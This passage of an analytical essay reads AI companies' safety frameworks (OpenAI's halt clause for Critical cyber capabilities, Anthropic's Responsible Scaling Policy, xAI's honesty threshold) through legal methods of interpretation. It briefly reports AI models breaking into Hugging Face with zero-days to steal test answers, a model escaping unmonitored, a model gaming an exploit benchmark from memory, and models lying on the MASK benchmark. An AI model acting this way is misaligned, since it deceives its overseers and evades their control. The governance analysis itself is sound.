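Once a model passes either test, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The biology and self-improvement rows are almost the same as this cyber row, but there OpenAI must specify the safeguards themselves, not standards for them. Lawyers normally presume that a change of wording marks a change of meaning. Here, careless editing is the more likely explanation, because the cyber row is garbled and calls for standards that meet a standard.

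Read literally, the clause ends the halt once the standards are written down, because to specify something is to set it out in detail. For High models, OpenAI required safeguards "meeting" the High standard, so the drafters could have required compliance here too but chose a different word. "Would meet" can also describe safeguards that nobody has built yet. The halt could therefore last only a few hours. It might never begin if OpenAI had written the standards before any model reached the threshold, and the clause does not oblige the company to publish them.

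The separate sentences about development close what otherwise looks like a large loophole. In several places, OpenAI states that Critical systems need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development", whether or not it plans to deploy them. The company must therefore stop development until it knows what adequate protection would be, and may then continue only with that protection in place.

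The combined effect is close to a halt that lasts until the safeguards work, with two differences. A halt stops all development of the model, whereas the duty to have safeguards allows compliant work to continue while the rest waits. The later duty also uses OpenAI's ordinary phrase "sufficiently minimize" instead of a special Critical standard.

The construction is odd because version 2 was unfinished. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The halt clause covers the gap until then. Stein-Perlman wrote at the time that the responses to Critical thresholds were "not yet specified". Mowshowitz compared the clause with version 1, under which OpenAI could not train a model while its risk remained critical, and called the new approach "a rather large retreat". A textualist can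 use the same comparison to argue that, because OpenAI replaced a rule about the remaining risk with a rule about specifying safeguards, a reader should hesitate to read the old rule back into the text.

The clause also does not specify what OpenAI must stop developing. The threshold concerns what "a model" can do, and the framework elsewhere refers to "the covered system", so the natural reading is that the clause covers only the model that reached Critical. A broader reading would add its successors, which are likely to be at least as capable. The broadest would stop all frontier development. But even the narrow reading is hard to apply, because developers train a model in stages and build each version from the last, and nobody has defined where one model ends and the next begins.

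"Development" can hardly mean every use of the model, since OpenAI's staff must run it to find out how dangerous it is. It is also unclear when the duty to halt begins. The threshold depends on what a model "can" do, whether or not anybody has noticed, but staff can act only on a finding or a suspicion. OpenAI expressly addressed suspicion in the separate duty to have safeguards during development, which covers models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but the halt clause has no similar wording.

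### July to September 2026

When Nolan asked experts whether the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July had reached Critical, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that "a plain reading of it would say yes". Johnston pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-days. But Johnston conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the threshold might require a more serious exploit, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

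The concession carries limited weight because the strategy test does not depend on severity. The models set out to solve a test, planned to steal the answers and carried out the plan against another company using zero-days. That fits the strategy wording fairly well. A defender of OpenAI could still question whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether one success shows a general ability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if the incident fell short of Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about "how this threshold works".

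OpenAI did not answer the question directly, but its later posts show that it rated neither of the July models Critical. It rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, High and described a different model, Astra, as the first to reach Critical. It did not explain which words of the threshold the July models did not meet.

Right after the incident, though, OpenAI did pause its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and it examined each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its results) on its latest models intended for deployment. These pauses covered more than one model, which is broader than the natural reading of the halt clause. But OpenAI had not found any model to be Critical, and it presented the pauses as a response to the incident, so they are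 poor evidence of how it understood "halt".

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, which had played no part in the July incident. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let other work continue. Paused work could resume once it complied, so this step fits a halt that lasts until safeguards are in place, though it covered only one model and part of its development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the same reading of the framework, reporting that it required a slowdown until Astra had "the right safeguards in place".

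The separate duty to have safeguards during development is a still better fit. It allows a partial pause, and it applies to a model that OpenAI expects to reach Critical, even if it hasn't yet. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak as "proud that we are erring on the side of caution", which is how people more often talk about a precaution than an obligation.

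By 18 August, OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, but it kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until staff had moved them to environments that met the requirements. It also held back its largest planned training run while smaller ones went ahead. The continued pause fits a halt that lasts until safeguards are in place. If a halt ends once the standards are defined, OpenAI could have argued that this one was already over. The smaller runs show that OpenAI did not think it had to stop everything.

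That day's post also announced the rewrite of the framework. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but by then it had suspected for eleven days that Astra had done so. A textualist would find no breach in the delay, because "we expect" is a forecast rather than a promise. But without the update, the stopgap clause was still in force when its condition was met.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Four days later, in the post confirming that Astra was Critical, OpenAI said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. If only a formal finding triggers the halt, the duty to stop arose when OpenAI was already starting up again, and the clause itself did not stop any runs. If a serious suspicion is enough, the duty arose on 7 August, and OpenAI responded with a partial pause.

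Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI had "specified" a Critical standard by then. The September post comes closest, stating that safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from building such exploits and must rapidly detect and contain dangerous actions by the model itself. It presents these as aims and does not specify what level of protection would meet them. OpenAI may have a fuller version in its internal Safeguards Report, but it published only a summary. The word "halt" does not appear in any of its three posts. On 1 September, OpenAI described the framework as requiring "stronger safeguards during development and before release", which paraphrases the separate duty and omits the halt clause.

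### How OpenAI applied its own threshold

OpenAI did not say which of the two tests Astra had passed, but its summary of the finding follows the exploit test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains enough evidence to check that test phrase by phrase:

| Words of the exploit test | Evidence on Astra | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system through previously unknown flaws | Very little |
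| "of all severity levels" | Code running outside the browser's protective sandbox; higher privileges on the operating system | Whether these are grave enough, since the framework has no scale |
| "many" | One browser and one operating system in OpenAI's expert-led tests; browsers, phones and cloud databases in tests by Irregular, a security company | How many is enough |
| "hardened" | Success against the browser's official stable release | Irregular saw no success against "fully hardened" targets |
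| "without human intervention" | Experts supervised for safety and could not offer ideas | Experts saw that the first version of the browser lacked some protections and set Astra to work on another |

The browser test shows how much can depend on the word "intervention". Astra's first successful attack took 29 hours, but experts later found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. A strict reader could call that request a human intervention, though most people would call it a correction to the experiment.

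A strict textualist could have withheld the rating on this evidence, but OpenAI gave it. OpenAI's safety overview also summarizes the definition loosely. It leaves out severity, changes "critical systems" to "well-protected systems", and changes "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". These changes may only be simplifications for a general audience, since the system card reprints the definition in full. Still, OpenAI does not seem to have hesitated in September over the phrase that made Johnston hesitate in July. By then, the generous reading also required less of the company, because it had already built most of the safeguards.

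OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Some readers had thought the framework ruled this out. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which models are "unsafe to be released publicly". Fortune (2025), however, had interpreted version 2 as allowing such a release if a rival had already released a similar model.

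OpenAI's framework says that Critical models "also" need safeguards during development, which adds a condition for release but does not forbid it. A rival's release matters only if OpenAI wants to lower its safeguards. Mowshowitz read this correctly in 2025 when he concluded that the plan was "not to stop releasing models" at High or even Critical but to rely on safeguards. The text was clear enough on this point, and readers who expected a ban were probably misled by the label "Critical", which sounds like a prohibition. Version 1 of the framework did prohibit deployment unless protective measures brought the risk down to medium.

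### "Deployed" and "frontier"

Scope words apply before any threshold because they determine which models a company must examine. OpenAI's framework covers new and updated deployments but does not define "deployment". Its examples include agents "deployed only internally", so a deployment need not be public to count.

The word "deployed" should hardly matter for Critical models, since the duties during development apply regardless of deployment plans. But deployment still affects whether the framework covers a model at all. A model that OpenAI is still training is covered only if the company's forecasts and threat models justify it, in which case staff choose a version of the model to test. A company that underestimates a model may therefore never ask whether it is Critical. Something similar happened with monitoring in July. Constantin reported an account by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub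 Pachocki, that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

"Deployed" has a narrower reach in OpenAI's other document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says this framework applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A reader who learns the term from one document may therefore misread it in the other. OpenAI has since begun to move away from deployment as the trigger. In September 2026, it argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing "any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

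That makes "frontier" more important, and it is the vaguer of the two words. It is a relative term, so an unchanged model can leave the frontier when a better one appears. It is also unclear whether the frontier is the company's own or the whole field's. A company's best model may trail the field, or its second-best may lead every other company's models. The framework gives two examples, o1 and o3, which were among OpenAI's strongest reasoning models.

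OpenAI's launch post for version 2 is more helpful. In it, the company promised to publish its findings with "each frontier model release", as it had done for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The list includes a small model, o3-mini, and two agents, Operator and deep research, which suggests that a model can count as frontier even if it is small or sold for one kind of task. Lawyers infer what a general word covers from the examples beside it, but the inference is weaker here because a company may publish more than its rule requires.

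Google's framework led to a dispute over what counts as an update. Brittney Gallagher gives the Midas Project's account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026). Google had committed to new evaluations whenever a model update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

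A Google spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. That answer does not satisfy the wording Gallagher quotes, which depends on what an update adds, not on whether the underlying model is new. "Material" is vague, but a jump this large clearly qualifies, although some of the gap may come from the longer reasoning, and the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison. Google's second answer, that it had carried out additional safety evaluations, is better. If it did, it kept that commitment as worded. Gallagher's complaint is largely that Google did not publish the evaluations, but publishing them is a separate duty.

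### Numbers read to the letter

A company can avoid much of this vagueness by setting a numerical limit. According to Gallagher, Elon Musk's company xAI did so in August 2025, when its framework barred the deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise takes to be true. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the benchmark.

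The 71.9% result was clearly over the threshold, so xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher reports that the rule covers any model. If so, a textualist has to reject xAI's argument, because Grok Code Fast 1 is a model and xAI deployed it. xAI needs an unwritten exception. There is some case for one, because MASK measures what a model asserts in answer to questions, and people use a coding model mainly to write software. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on a computer than when it only talks.

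xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", evidently by a slip, because only a rate of dishonesty would fall just below the threshold. Read to the letter, the rule allowed the release. Yet a model that lies 49% of the time is no safer in any useful sense than one that lies 51% of the time, and the difference may not even be real. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three percentage points either way. A figure makes a rule easy to check, but it also makes a hair's breadth decisive.

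OpenAI uses its target scores only to decide when to look more closely, and the Astra system card contains good reasons for this caution. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected the result was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

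In biology, the error may be in the opposite direction. On a protein test with a warning level of 30%, Astra scored zero, while its weaker predecessor scored 7.6%. Under a rule based only on the score, this result would have counted as reassuring. OpenAI retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of Astra had inferred from the name of a setting that each question had only one right answer.

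Judgment can correct for faults like these, but it also brings back the discretion that a number was meant to remove. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz concluded that the first version of the framework relied on "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

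## Purpose: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and what it was for

To honour a framework's spirit, a reader first has to know what it was for, and purposivists have a procedure for finding out. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, is a good test of that procedure because people who worked on the policy and people who criticised it have given different accounts of its aim.

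### How a purposivist reads a clause

The best-known version of the procedure comes from Henry Hart (not the philosopher H. L. A. Hart) and Albert Sacks, who taught at Harvard Law School in the 1950s. Stack (2012) describes it in *Interpreting regulations*. A judge decides what purpose to attribute to the statute and to the provision in dispute, then interprets the words to carry out that purpose as well as possible. The judge may not give the words "a meaning they will not bear" or override a settled policy that certain results need a clear statement, such as the rule that a legislature must speak plainly to make something a crime.

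Most of the difficulty is in the first step. Hart and Sacks told judges to begin with any statement of purpose in the statute itself and to accept it if it fits the text and bears on the question. Without one, judges have to infer the purpose from the wording, the earlier law and the "mischief", meaning the problem the legislature set out to cure. They should presume the legislators were reasonable people with reasonable aims, unless the statute unmistakably shows otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for members of Congress, reduces the method to asking what problem Congress was trying to solve and whether the proposed reading fits the solution.

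Even Easterbrook (1994), a judge defending close reading in *Text, History, and Structure in Statutory Interpretation*, includes "the problems the authors were addressing" among the things that give words their meaning. Manning (2006), in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, argues that the two camps still differ over which kind of context gets priority. Textualists prefer evidence about how a reasonable person uses words, and purposivists prefer evidence about how a reasonable person solves problems. If a company promised to guard an AI model against "insiders", a textualist would study how people in the field use that word, while a purposivist would ask which thieves the company needed to stop.

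### Narrow and broad purposes

In 1885 Congress banned bringing foreigners into the United States under contract "to perform labor or service of any kind". A New York church then hired an English clergyman, and the government sued. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), the Supreme Court accepted that the words covered the contract but ruled for the church, because Congress had wanted to stop employers from importing cheap unskilled labourers.

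The church won because the court stated the law's purpose narrowly. The court could also fairly have said that the purpose was to protect American workers in general from competitors hired abroad. On that reading, the church should have lost, because American clergymen needed jobs too.

Hart and Sacks knew about this problem. According to Stack, they wrote that purposes can exist at a level of "great generality", at a level specific enough to settle a particular application, and in hierarchies. This describes the problem but doesn't solve it. Sales (2024), a speech by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, suggests that disputes about meaning "tend to resolve into disputes about purpose", and adds that even an express declaration of purpose needs interpreting. Readers of safety frameworks at least have such declarations to start from.

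### The commitment of 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's 2023 policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The measures were grouped into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The third level, ASL-3, included protections against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its newest model was low.

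The wording of the commitment leaves little room for argument. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund read it as a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put the required protections in place in time. The commitment was never quite absolute, because Anthropic warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise the commitment if other developers were not keeping similar promises.

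Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The standards for keeping catastrophic risk low are mostly in the second group, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to build protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

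In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports on its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for better protection. It calls the roadmap's contents "public goals", not hard commitments. It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
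- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic. The company adds that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

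### Was the pause the point?

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and defended it at length on the day Anthropic released it. Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of such policies, started advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined full-time in January 2025. The defence is therefore better evidence about the aims of this type of policy than about what Anthropic's first drafters meant. Karnofsky presents it as a personal view, not that of METR or Anthropic. An author's later recollection also has weaknesses as evidence.

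In Karnofsky's account, the policies had three goals. The first was to make developers work urgently on protections. A company that has publicly said a model is unsafe without a certain safeguard will try hard to build it, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to try out practices that lawmakers could later require, and the third was to build agreement about what the risks are and how to reduce them. In his account, a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal.

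Many readers had understood the policy differently. They thought Anthropic was binding itself in advance so that it could not give in to commercial pressure when a dangerous model was nearly ready. Some hoped the commitment would help the company's leaders refuse investors who wanted them to spend less on safety. These readers considered the commitment to pause essential, because a promise that Anthropic could drop when it became expensive would fail at the only time it was needed. Karnofsky concedes that the policy easily gave this impression and that Anthropic was responsible.

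The two accounts are more similar than they look, because urgency needs some penalty for failure. Karnofsky admits that the risk of embarrassment and a bad performance review is a weaker incentive than the risk of having to stop training models. A reader could accept his first goal and still conclude that a firm pause clause serves it best.

Karnofsky answers that the threat worked only when staff could meet the target. Under ASL-3, Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required work from many teams with other priorities. The next level seemed to require security against state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without a pause that might last years. Staff could try long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount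 of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the abilities that would trigger the requirement, though he does not say that Anthropic's findings were unreasonable.

Some early evidence on the replacement comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It reports that the company met one goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons and comparing it with the results of its public bounty programme. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting the goal, so it was not trivial. But this result cannot show what Anthropic would do if a goal conflicted with a launch.

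The choice of purpose matters most if Anthropic can't build the required safeguards and its rivals carry on regardless:

| Purpose attributed to the 2023 commitment | What Anthropic should do |
|---|---|
| Keep the risk from its own models acceptable | Stop |
| Tie its hands against commercial pressure | Stop, above all if stopping is expensive |
| Make staff work urgently on safeguards | Unclear: stopping keeps the threat credible, but an impossible target motivates nobody |
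| Lower the risk to the world | Carry on, if stopping would leave the field to less careful developers |

Hart and Sacks would start with the document's stated aim, which changed between versions. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which is the purpose in the first row. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first text of version 3, opens with the aim that the benefits of its models should exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", which is much closer to the purpose in the last row.

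### Reading a clause and amending it

A purposivist might use the broad aim to argue that the 2023 commitment never required a pause that would make the world less safe. The argument fails at Hart and Sacks's third step. A promise "not to train or deploy" without certain measures can't bear the meaning that Anthropic may train and deploy without them, so Anthropic had to change the words to get that result.

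Version 3 amended the old clause and cited a purpose for doing so, rather than reinterpreting the clause in light of that purpose. In version 3.4, Anthropic calls the new approach "a change from our previous RSP" and writes that the earlier policy "committed" it to reducing its own risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Karnofsky describes the change a little more softly, as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments". The official wording is the better evidence because the company had no obvious reason to overstate what it was giving up.

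Under one available reading, Anthropic could have kept the old text and invoked the warning about careless competitors. Karnofsky considered this and was mildly against it, partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. It would also have been hard to justify, since Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Whether a company reinterprets a commitment or amends it affects what critics can fairly complain about. Critics can challenge an interpretation as a wrong account of what the company had already promised. If the company amends the commitment, they have to ask instead whether the new rule is a good one and whether the company should have kept the old one. By amending its policy, Anthropic accepted that critics had understood the old words correctly. In February 2026, OpenAI instead explained the "intended meaning" of its clause on misaligned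 models and left the wording unchanged. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse, but thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints.

Anthropic has also kept the policy's text and purpose apart in smaller matters. In a review of the policy's first year, which Anthropic (2026) keeps among its past updates, the company admitted that it had missed "the full letter" of a few requirements. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic counted the delay as a shortfall, though a bold purposivist could have argued that a better test, even if late, satisfies a rule whose aim is good testing. The company used the purpose to explain why the delay had done little harm, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six.

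Purpose can also lead a company to do more than a clause requires. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks of misalignment once a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but that this was increasingly hard to establish. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The reason for the clause applied to Opus 4.6 almost as strongly as if the model had reached the threshold.

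Anthropic's April 2026 amendment was a clarification, as the company said. Version 3 lists situations in which Anthropic will delay. Lawyers sometimes infer from a list that its drafters meant to exclude whatever they left off, so the policy might seem to rule out delay in any other situation. A reader who knows what a safety policy is for would reject that inference, and the amendment removed any doubt by stating that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate.

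Anthropic used that freedom on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause does not apply to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news and that the AI safety community had been increasingly critical of the company. Those who wanted the policy to bind Anthropic got a pause, but they had valued the old text because it would have left Anthropic no choice.

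### Insiders at the cloud companies

A dispute in November 2025 concerned a clause that was still in force. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic had promised more security than it could deliver.

Version 2.2 required a model at ASL-3 to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. Anthropic's list of attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined by their access to "systems that process model weights". But Anthropic runs its models in Amazon's and Google's data centres, and had just added Microsoft's. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved, the company's own espionage team could access the machines and copy the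 weights.

Anthropic gave two answers. Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Karnofsky replied that the scenario was outside the policy's scope, because Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders in an update of 14 May 2025. The answers are compatible, since a company can apply a standard everywhere even if the standard doesn't cover every attacker. Karnofsky's answer depends on whether a Google executive can count as an "insider" at Anthropic.

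The text mostly favours Habryka. The list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and a separate provision requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard in a partner's environment. In the changelog, Anthropic justified the exclusion by pointing to "the relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. Karnofsky's best textual point was that security specialists use the word more broadly, for which he cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka had asked several other people, and none of them found the broader sense reasonable here.

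Karnofsky argued mainly from the policy's purpose. At this level of ability, Karnofsky was chiefly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought that security against most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that threat and that theft by a large cloud company would add little to it. The policy gives this argument some support. Anthropic left the most capable attackers out of the standard on the ground that a stolen model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, which is surely true of Google, since it builds comparable models itself.

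Yet Anthropic also put corporate espionage teams on the list. Such teams steal for commercial advantage, and few of them are likely to build a biological weapon. Their inclusion is hard to explain if the standard's only purpose was to keep weights from terrorists. It makes more sense if Anthropic also wanted to keep its models from competitors, or if it was using well-known kinds of attacker to indicate how skilled an attack its defences had to withstand. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and others had a lower standard in mind.

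The discussion then turned to what "access" meant. Habryka estimated that the literal definition, access to systems that process the weights, would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included the cloud companies, while readers of the policy had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and doubted that the partners had thousands of those. He was not sure why the clause was worded that way, "even after asking around". The update was six months old at the time. Karnofsky had joined the company four months before the update took effect, to work mainly on this policy.

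Each definition causes a problem for Anthropic. Under Karnofsky's definition, an executive who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion doesn't apply and Habryka's complaint stands. The literal definition may count the executive as a sophisticated insider, but then the excluded group is no longer small, and Anthropic excluded it partly because it was small. Anthropic's conclusion fits the purpose Karnofsky described, and the wording just about allows it, but Habryka's reading is a better account of what the clause promised. That does not prove a breach, because Karnofsky also guessed that people without authorised access would find the weights hard to copy, and Clinton could not discuss the partners' security in public.

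Habryka suggested an explicit exception for cloud providers or, failing that, a different word or a definition, and Karnofsky agreed to push for clearer wording. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers of such models show that individuals and "relatively small teams" could not do much more harm with stolen weights, and that they take precautions against "opportunistic theft". This is close to the purpose Karnofsky had read into the earlier version. Elsewhere, Anthropic refers to "employees and other insiders", and in one place it counts AI systems as insiders too.

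### Compromise

Textualists often quote the US Supreme Court's statement in *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987) that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". Legislators who share an aim still disagree about how much to give up for it, and they settle the disagreement in the details of the statute. The law in the *Holy Trinity* case had exceptions for actors, lecturers and singers but none for clergymen, so the court in effect gave the church an exception that Congress had not. Manning argues that legislators can fix the limits of an awkward compromise only through detailed wording, and that a judge who makes a statute more consistent with its general aim takes that means away from them. Textualists also tend to doubt that a statute reflects any shared goal beyond its terms, a tendency that Nelson (2005) connects with their view of how legislatures work.

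Anthropic's policy was a compromise too. The company chose to guard against criminals but not against the best-placed insiders, and Karnofsky writes of seeking the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". A critic who assumes that safety was the only aim of every clause will find promises that nobody made. Managers may also remove terms that safety staff had bargained for if they interpret every clause with competitiveness in mind. Habryka thought the security commitments were "unrealistically aggressive" and did not consider Anthropic's conduct especially reckless, but he still objected because "what I do care about is the RSP meaning anything at all".

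Purposivists can reply that this objection applies to a cruder method than theirs. Under Hart and Sacks's procedure, each provision has its own purpose, and a judge can recognise when that purpose was to strike a balance. They can also reply that even carefully chosen wording often can't settle a question on its own.

For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in February 2026 was whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the pace. Then someone asked about a case in which progress was steady or slowing, but would have been far slower without AI's help. In July, Anthropic answered that this case would not count, because it wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", when AI speeds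 up the development of better AI. The same case would have counted if the aim had been to notice when the company had come to depend on AI for its research.

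## Outside evidence: drafts, posts, testimony and practice

Anthropic published that answer with a new version of its policy, where later readers can find it. When a company explains what its text meant without changing it, readers have to decide how much weight to give the explanation. Courts have the same problem with contracts and have long disagreed about how much outside evidence they may consider.

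### Two courts, two approaches

The usual starting point is the parol evidence rule. Once two parties have put their final agreement in writing, neither can use earlier talks, letters or drafts to add a term or contradict one. They can still amend the contract later, and either can still show that the other obtained it by fraud. Courts disagree about whether a party can use outside evidence to explain the written terms rather than change them.

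New York is strict about outside evidence. In 1986 a developer agreed to buy two acres on Long Island for $750,000. A lawsuit over the land was pending, so the parties added a paragraph that let "either party" cancel if the suit was still unresolved on 1 June 1987. The suit was unresolved on that date, and the sellers cancelled, although the developer wanted to go ahead. The developer's vice-president swore that the paragraph was there only to protect the developer, which had feared trouble getting a construction loan. The sellers did not contradict this, and an appeals court ordered the sale.

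New York's highest court reversed that decision. Kaye (1990), in *W.W.W. Associates, Inc. v. Giancontieri*, held that a court may not use outside evidence to create an ambiguity in a document that is complete and clear on its face. Lawyers call this the "four corners" approach, because the judge looks only at the document. Nearby paragraphs gave certain rights to the buyer alone, so the parties knew how to write a one-sided term. The contract also had a merger clause, stating that the document was the whole agreement. Kaye defended the rule as a protection against perjury, the death of witnesses and faulty memory.

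California had taken a looser approach in 1968. A contractor agreed to replace the cover of a power company's steam turbine and to "indemnify" the company against loss from "injury to property". The cover fell on the turbine, and the company sued for the repair bill of about $25,000. The contractor argued that the clause covered only other people's property. The trial judge thought the wording was typical of clauses with that limit, but ruled that its plain meaning included the turbine and refused to hear evidence against that reading.

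Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co.*, Traynor (1968) held that a judge should admit outside evidence if it helps to prove a meaning to which the words are "reasonably susceptible", even if they look clear. The judge therefore has to consider the evidence provisionally before deciding whether the words can bear that meaning. But a party may still use the evidence only to explain the written terms, not to add to them or vary them. The court reversed the judgment and left the meaning of the disputed clause for a new trial.

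*On Plain Meaning and Pacific Gas* (Klass, 2016) recounts that an intermediate court also thought the clause had a plain meaning, but the opposite of the one the other court found. This disagreement is a difficulty for any argument that stops at plain meaning, including the claim that OpenAI's clause on misaligned models "doesn't look ambiguous".

The two approaches would treat that clause differently. The New York Court of Appeals saw no need for outside evidence in *Hudson-Port Ewen Associates, L.P. v. Kuo* (1991) where the contract as a whole resolves an ambiguity in one clause. A New York judge who thought the rest of OpenAI's framework favoured the critics could decide the question without asking what OpenAI had intended. A Californian judge would hear the outside evidence, because the clause can reasonably be read as OpenAI reads it. OpenAI would then have to show that its autonomy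 condition explains the requirement and doesn't add to it. It has a fair argument, since the condition is already in the same row of the table, though in a different column.

The evidence in the two cases also differed in quality. In New York, the buyer relied on a statement its own officer made after the dispute had reached court. In California, the contractor offered admissions by the power company's agents and its own conduct under similar contracts with the company. A judge can exclude weak evidence, but a reader of a safety framework will see all of it and has to decide how much weight to give each piece.

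### The trouble with legislative history

Lawyers who interpret statutes have a similar argument over legislative history, which includes committee reports, floor speeches and earlier drafts of a bill. American judges relied on it heavily for much of the twentieth century. Textualists object that legislators vote on the statute, not the report, and that several hundred people seldom share a single intention. They add that staff and lobbyists can plant a remark in the record so that a court will adopt a reading they could not get the legislature to pass. The record is also so large that a judge can nearly always find support in it for a preferred reading. Judge Harold Leventhal is said to have compared using legislative history to looking over a crowd and picking out one's friends.

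Defenders reply that legislators often know a bill mainly through the committee's report, so the report is good evidence of what they thought they were passing. That defence does not cover what legislators say after the law is passed. In 2011 the US Supreme Court called such post-enactment legislative history "a contradiction in terms".

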